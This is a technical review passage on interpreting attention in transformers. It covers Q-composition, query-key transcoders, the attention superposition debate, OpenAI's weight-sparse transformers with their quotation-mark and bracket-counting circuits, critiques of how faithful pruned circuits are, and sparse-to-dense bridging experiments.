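Parameter decomposition revealed a case of Q-composition in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, which predicts ">" after "< u , v". In layer 1, the pieces for previous-token attention and for boundaries carry information about "<" to "v". This information partly triggers a layer 2 query for an opening bracket. Removing the relevant layer 1 output pieces at "v" reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015.

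Query-key transcoders rebuild the inputs to the attention pattern. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses one transcoder for the queries and another for the keys in each layer of GPT-2. The query of head h becomes

q_h ≈ b_h + Σ_i a_i u_i,h

where b_h is a constant, a_i is the strength of feature i, and u_i,h is what that feature adds to the head's query. Keys have the same form. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers. One feature can affect every head in its layer, as a piece of W_Q can, but the features come from a newly trained network and need not correspond to parts of the model's weights.

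This method learns separately what to match and what to move. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that the two should be learned together. Features trained without regard to how heads move them were harder to interpret than those of a multi-token transcoder, which learns both together.

### Is this attention superposition?

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one attentional behaviour can be spread over several heads that also do other things. In an invented example, two heads attend fully to the same token. One writes (1, 1) and the other writes (1, −1), where the first coordinate raises the logit of "Paris" and the second raises the logit of "London". Their outputs add up to (2, 0), which raises only the logit of "Paris". A researcher who looked at either head alone would wrongly conclude that the model was also adjusting its prediction of "London".

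In 2025, Jermyn et al. reported significant evidence for attention superposition, mainly that results were worse when each feature could use only one head. They also trained one autoencoder on the values of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. This suggests that some behaviours span several layers. He et al. found that about 25 per cent of Lorsa units draw on more than one head.

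However, Luger and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Progress on Attention*, wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They still suspect that it occurs, but want to see a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The heads that measure line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify, because each can be understood alone. They would also be convinced by a behaviour that comes from the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when it is most active.

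The earlier results don't meet this standard, because heads can share a behaviour without obscuring it. For example, one Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M continues repeated phrases with "you", and two induction heads in layer 5 contribute to it almost equally. This duplication could also explain part of the transcoder result. If two heads do the same job, a transcoder that allows only one head per feature needs two features to describe it.

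Previous-token attention in the Goodfire model doesn't meet the standard either, since the pattern of head 1.1 alone reveals it. The "it is" detector is mostly in one head. Attention to boundaries comes closer, because several heads mix it with attention to the previous token, but it is visible in head 1.4. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have found attention superposition, a term they reserve for cases where an attention layer uses fewer heads than the number of computations those heads carry out.

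### Behaviours that need many directions

Luger and colleagues list four obstacles to breaking attention layers into understandable units:

- Researchers have studied few attentional behaviours in detail, especially over long distances.
- A head can combine unrelated behaviours.
- Superposition may spread a behaviour over several heads.
- A behaviour may have a high rank, which means that it needs many directions at once, even after a method has separated it from everything else.

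Copying is probably a high-rank behaviour, and methods that allow only one output direction per unit split it across several units. For instance, He and colleagues found separate Lorsa units for induction on "you", on last names and on abbreviations.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural boundary between narrow and broad behaviours by grouping features that use the same mix of heads. They expected many small groups and a few large ones if some behaviours needed one output direction and others needed many. Instead, the group sizes varied smoothly, with no sign of two separate populations.

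The QK side is also hard to reduce to single directions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each had one query direction and one key direction. They couldn't match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Likewise, He and colleagues found that Lorsa performed much worse with smaller QK circuits, which is why its units share full-sized ones.

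Some parts of the QK computation are simpler. The subspaces that Lee and colleagues found for categories of meaning and for binding are low-rank. Luger and colleagues suggest that most attentional behaviours might need only two to six directions, though some could need nearly as many as a head has.

Parameter decomposition also starts from rank-one pieces, but it can then group them into larger components. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this grouping step because most pieces were understandable on their own. The current version groups only pieces that tend to be important at the same token, so it could miss the connection between an induction head's query and key pieces, which act at different positions.

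## Closing quotation marks: a circuit in a model trained with few connections

Parameter decomposition looks for simple units in a trained model. Another approach is to train a model whose weights are simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. One of the resulting circuits closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark and needs only nine weights.

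### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers. After every training step, the software keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every entry at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

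Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Spreading a concept over many channels, as models do in superposition, would use up scarce weights, so training tends to produce more compact representations. The model keeps one dense component, a table that adds to each logit based on the current token alone. This table stores bigram statistics, much like the direct path in the one-layer model, so the sparse weights can be used for other computations.

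### Pruning out a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two possible next tokens, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than heads. A node can be one neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or one residual channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

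The search gives every node an on–off switch and trains the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is held at its average value over the training data. The usual target was an error of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. The researchers also ablated only the circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

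Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation over activation patching because patching can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the name unchanged and can't reveal the nodes that copy it.

### The quotation-mark circuit

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In the task, the string follows an opening bracket, so it starts with the token `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

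1. At the opening token, two neurons in the first MLP layer read the embedding. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the kind.
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the detector as its key. Its query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening token.
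3. The head uses the record of the kind as its value and copies it to the end of the string.
4. There, a positive value raises the logit of the closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), it uses five residual channels, the two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel.

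This is the QK/OV split in nearly its simplest form. With a constant query, the general formulas reduce to

attention score = c × detector_k / sqrt(d_head)

output at q = Σ_k A_qk × kind_k × w

where detector_k and kind_k are the outputs of the two neurons at position k, c is a constant, and w is a fixed vector. The QK circuit uses only the detector, and the OV circuit uses only the kind.

Changing the kind of mark therefore reverses the output without affecting the attention pattern, as changing "dogs" to "dog" did in the invented single-head example. A longer text weakens the output but doesn't reverse it. If the opening token scores 6 and every other token scores 0, the opening token gets 98 per cent of the attention in a text of ten tokens and 67 per cent in a text of 200.

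Treating the query as constant is a simplification. Gao and colleagues tested it by fixing the query at one value across all the training data, which raised the prediction error by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero raised the error by 0.000147, so most of the query's usefulness comes from its constant part.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges, including the nine in the circuit, so the researchers hope that someone could find a circuit like this by following the weights, without choosing a task first. But some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data. The description doesn't explain how the head would choose between several earlier quotations of different kinds. Some key channels in these models grow steadily through the text, which favours recent tokens, but the researchers don't say whether the one in this circuit does.

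### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicts

In another task, the model must close a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. Two heads do this.

The first head has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so it spreads its attention evenly over the text. One of its value channels is active at every opening bracket. The head's output is therefore the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens, which the model uses as a measure of depth.

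The second head turns this measure of depth into a yes-or-no answer. Its query depends on the depth, an example of Q-composition. The head also has an attention sink, an extra constant in the softmax denominator that lets its attention weights sum to less than one. When the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When the depth is high enough, the head attends to the text and raises the logit of the double bracket.

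Because the first head takes an average, the circuit should fail on long lists. Suppose the second head switches on at a depth of 0.07. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has a depth of 0.10, and a flat list with one has a depth of 0.05. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its depth falls to 0.05, and the model should close it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues found this error in the complete model, not just in the pruned circuit. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. These are stronger tests than the ablations because they check predicted mistakes on new inputs.

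This circuit would be harder to find from the weights alone. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217.

A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, resembles induction. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a later head matches it against that copy and retrieves the type. This is K-composition. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the one for quotation marks.

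### Smaller circuits at a high price

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one (whose weights are mostly nonzero) that predicted its training data about equally well. At the same level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

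Removing weights from a finished model would take less compute, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image-recognition transformers pruned in this way. Their circuits contained fewer weights only because the models did, and made up at least as large a share of the model's weights as circuits in the unpruned models.

Fine-tuning an existing model to attend to fewer tokens looks more promising. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports circuits with up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. This method simplifies the attention patterns, whereas Gao and colleagues restrict every weight matrix.

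### Readable weights, unfaithful circuits

Two studies from 2026 separate the question of whether sparse weights are readable from the question of whether the pruned circuits are accurate.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights from MLP layers. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. The rule describes when the weight matters but not what it computes. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and keeping it everywhere else preserved at most 25 per cent. On new text, about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had rules that passed reliably, as did 10 per cent in another sparse model. The rates for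 two dense models were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent.

One of the weights in the quotation-mark circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. A rule based on tokens up to eight positions back could describe this weight, but one based only on the current token could not.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. But the pruned circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

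In one case, the model must choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. A head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so its attention is uniform, but it still gets the answer because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Pruning removed the QK circuit and left only the OV circuit, so the explanation omits how the full model's head finds the name.

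Pruning could produce a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. In another test, many pruned circuits had learned to choose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, although the full model based its choice on the first name.

Drori concludes that the pruning caused the problem, not sparse training. The criticism may apply less to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who set deleted nodes to their average values. Drori set them to zero, and suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions with activation patching and predicted errors in the unpruned model. But they acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness.

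### Making the values readable

A model can also have readable attention without sparse weights. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changed only the OV side of each head. The new value is

v = σ(W_V x)

where σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. Each value channel can then act as a detector, with 1 meaning that a property is present and 0 that it is absent. The queries, keys and output matrix keep their usual form. Extra penalties during training encourage channels to stay off most of the time and to avoid values in the middle.

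A more elaborate version combines pairs of detectors into "A and B" and "A and not B". An earlier design forced each head's output to correspond to words. It failed because the heads learned to produce the same output regardless of the text.

Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters and counted a channel as selective if its value varied with the text and was usually close to 0 or 1. When the only penalty was for being on, 44 to 62 per cent of the new channels were selective, depending on the design. One responded to words for people, such as "everyone" and "politicians", but only about half of the selective channels had a clear meaning.

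Oskin describes the models' performance as on a par with an ordinary model. The results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, suggest some cost:

| Model | Passes over the data | Accuracy | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 25.4% | 109.4 |
| Half the heads changed, both penalties | 1 | 25.7% | 112.5 |
| All heads changed, both penalties | 1 | 23.1% | 146.2 |
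| All heads changed, "on" penalty only | 1 | 21.4% | 189.6 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 27.5% | 78.1 |
| Paired detectors, with redesigned MLP layers | 2 | 26.4% | 98.2 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But the last model's perplexity was 26 per cent higher than the ordinary model's after two passes, up from 6 per cent after one.

Oskin didn't analyze the QK side because attention patterns are easy to plot, but a plot doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

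### Do ordinary models compute the same way?

A model trained to be readable may solve a task differently from an ordinary one, in which case its circuits would be poor guides to the models people use. Gao and colleagues reply that sparse and dense models may well share patterns of circuitry, and offer preliminary evidence.

Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models from different training runs do. This is weak evidence that they share mechanisms, since some tokens are hard for any model to predict. The bracket error is more specific evidence, because dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, as they would if they averaged over the text, though they could fail for another reason.

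The most direct evidence comes from linking the two kinds of model. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded accurate translation and also required predictions to stay close to the dense model's when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

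They then changed the sparse model's channel for the kind of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. The dense model therefore represents the kind of mark in a direction that the bridge can find. The experiment doesn't show that a dense head uses one signal as its key and another as its value. Also, the bridges' training itself pushes the two models to correspond.

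Comparing circuits directly is difficult too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in short logical proofs. Circuits from a dense model and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The most important heads overlapped much more, but that overlap fell sharply when the software broke ties between equally ranked heads at random instead of in a fixed way. Low overlap wouldn't rule out a shared mechanism, as Xu's repeated training runs showed.

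Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train the most capable models with so few connections. They propose building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which patterns to look for in larger ones. Another option is to bridge a sparse model to a leading dense model on a narrow range of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.
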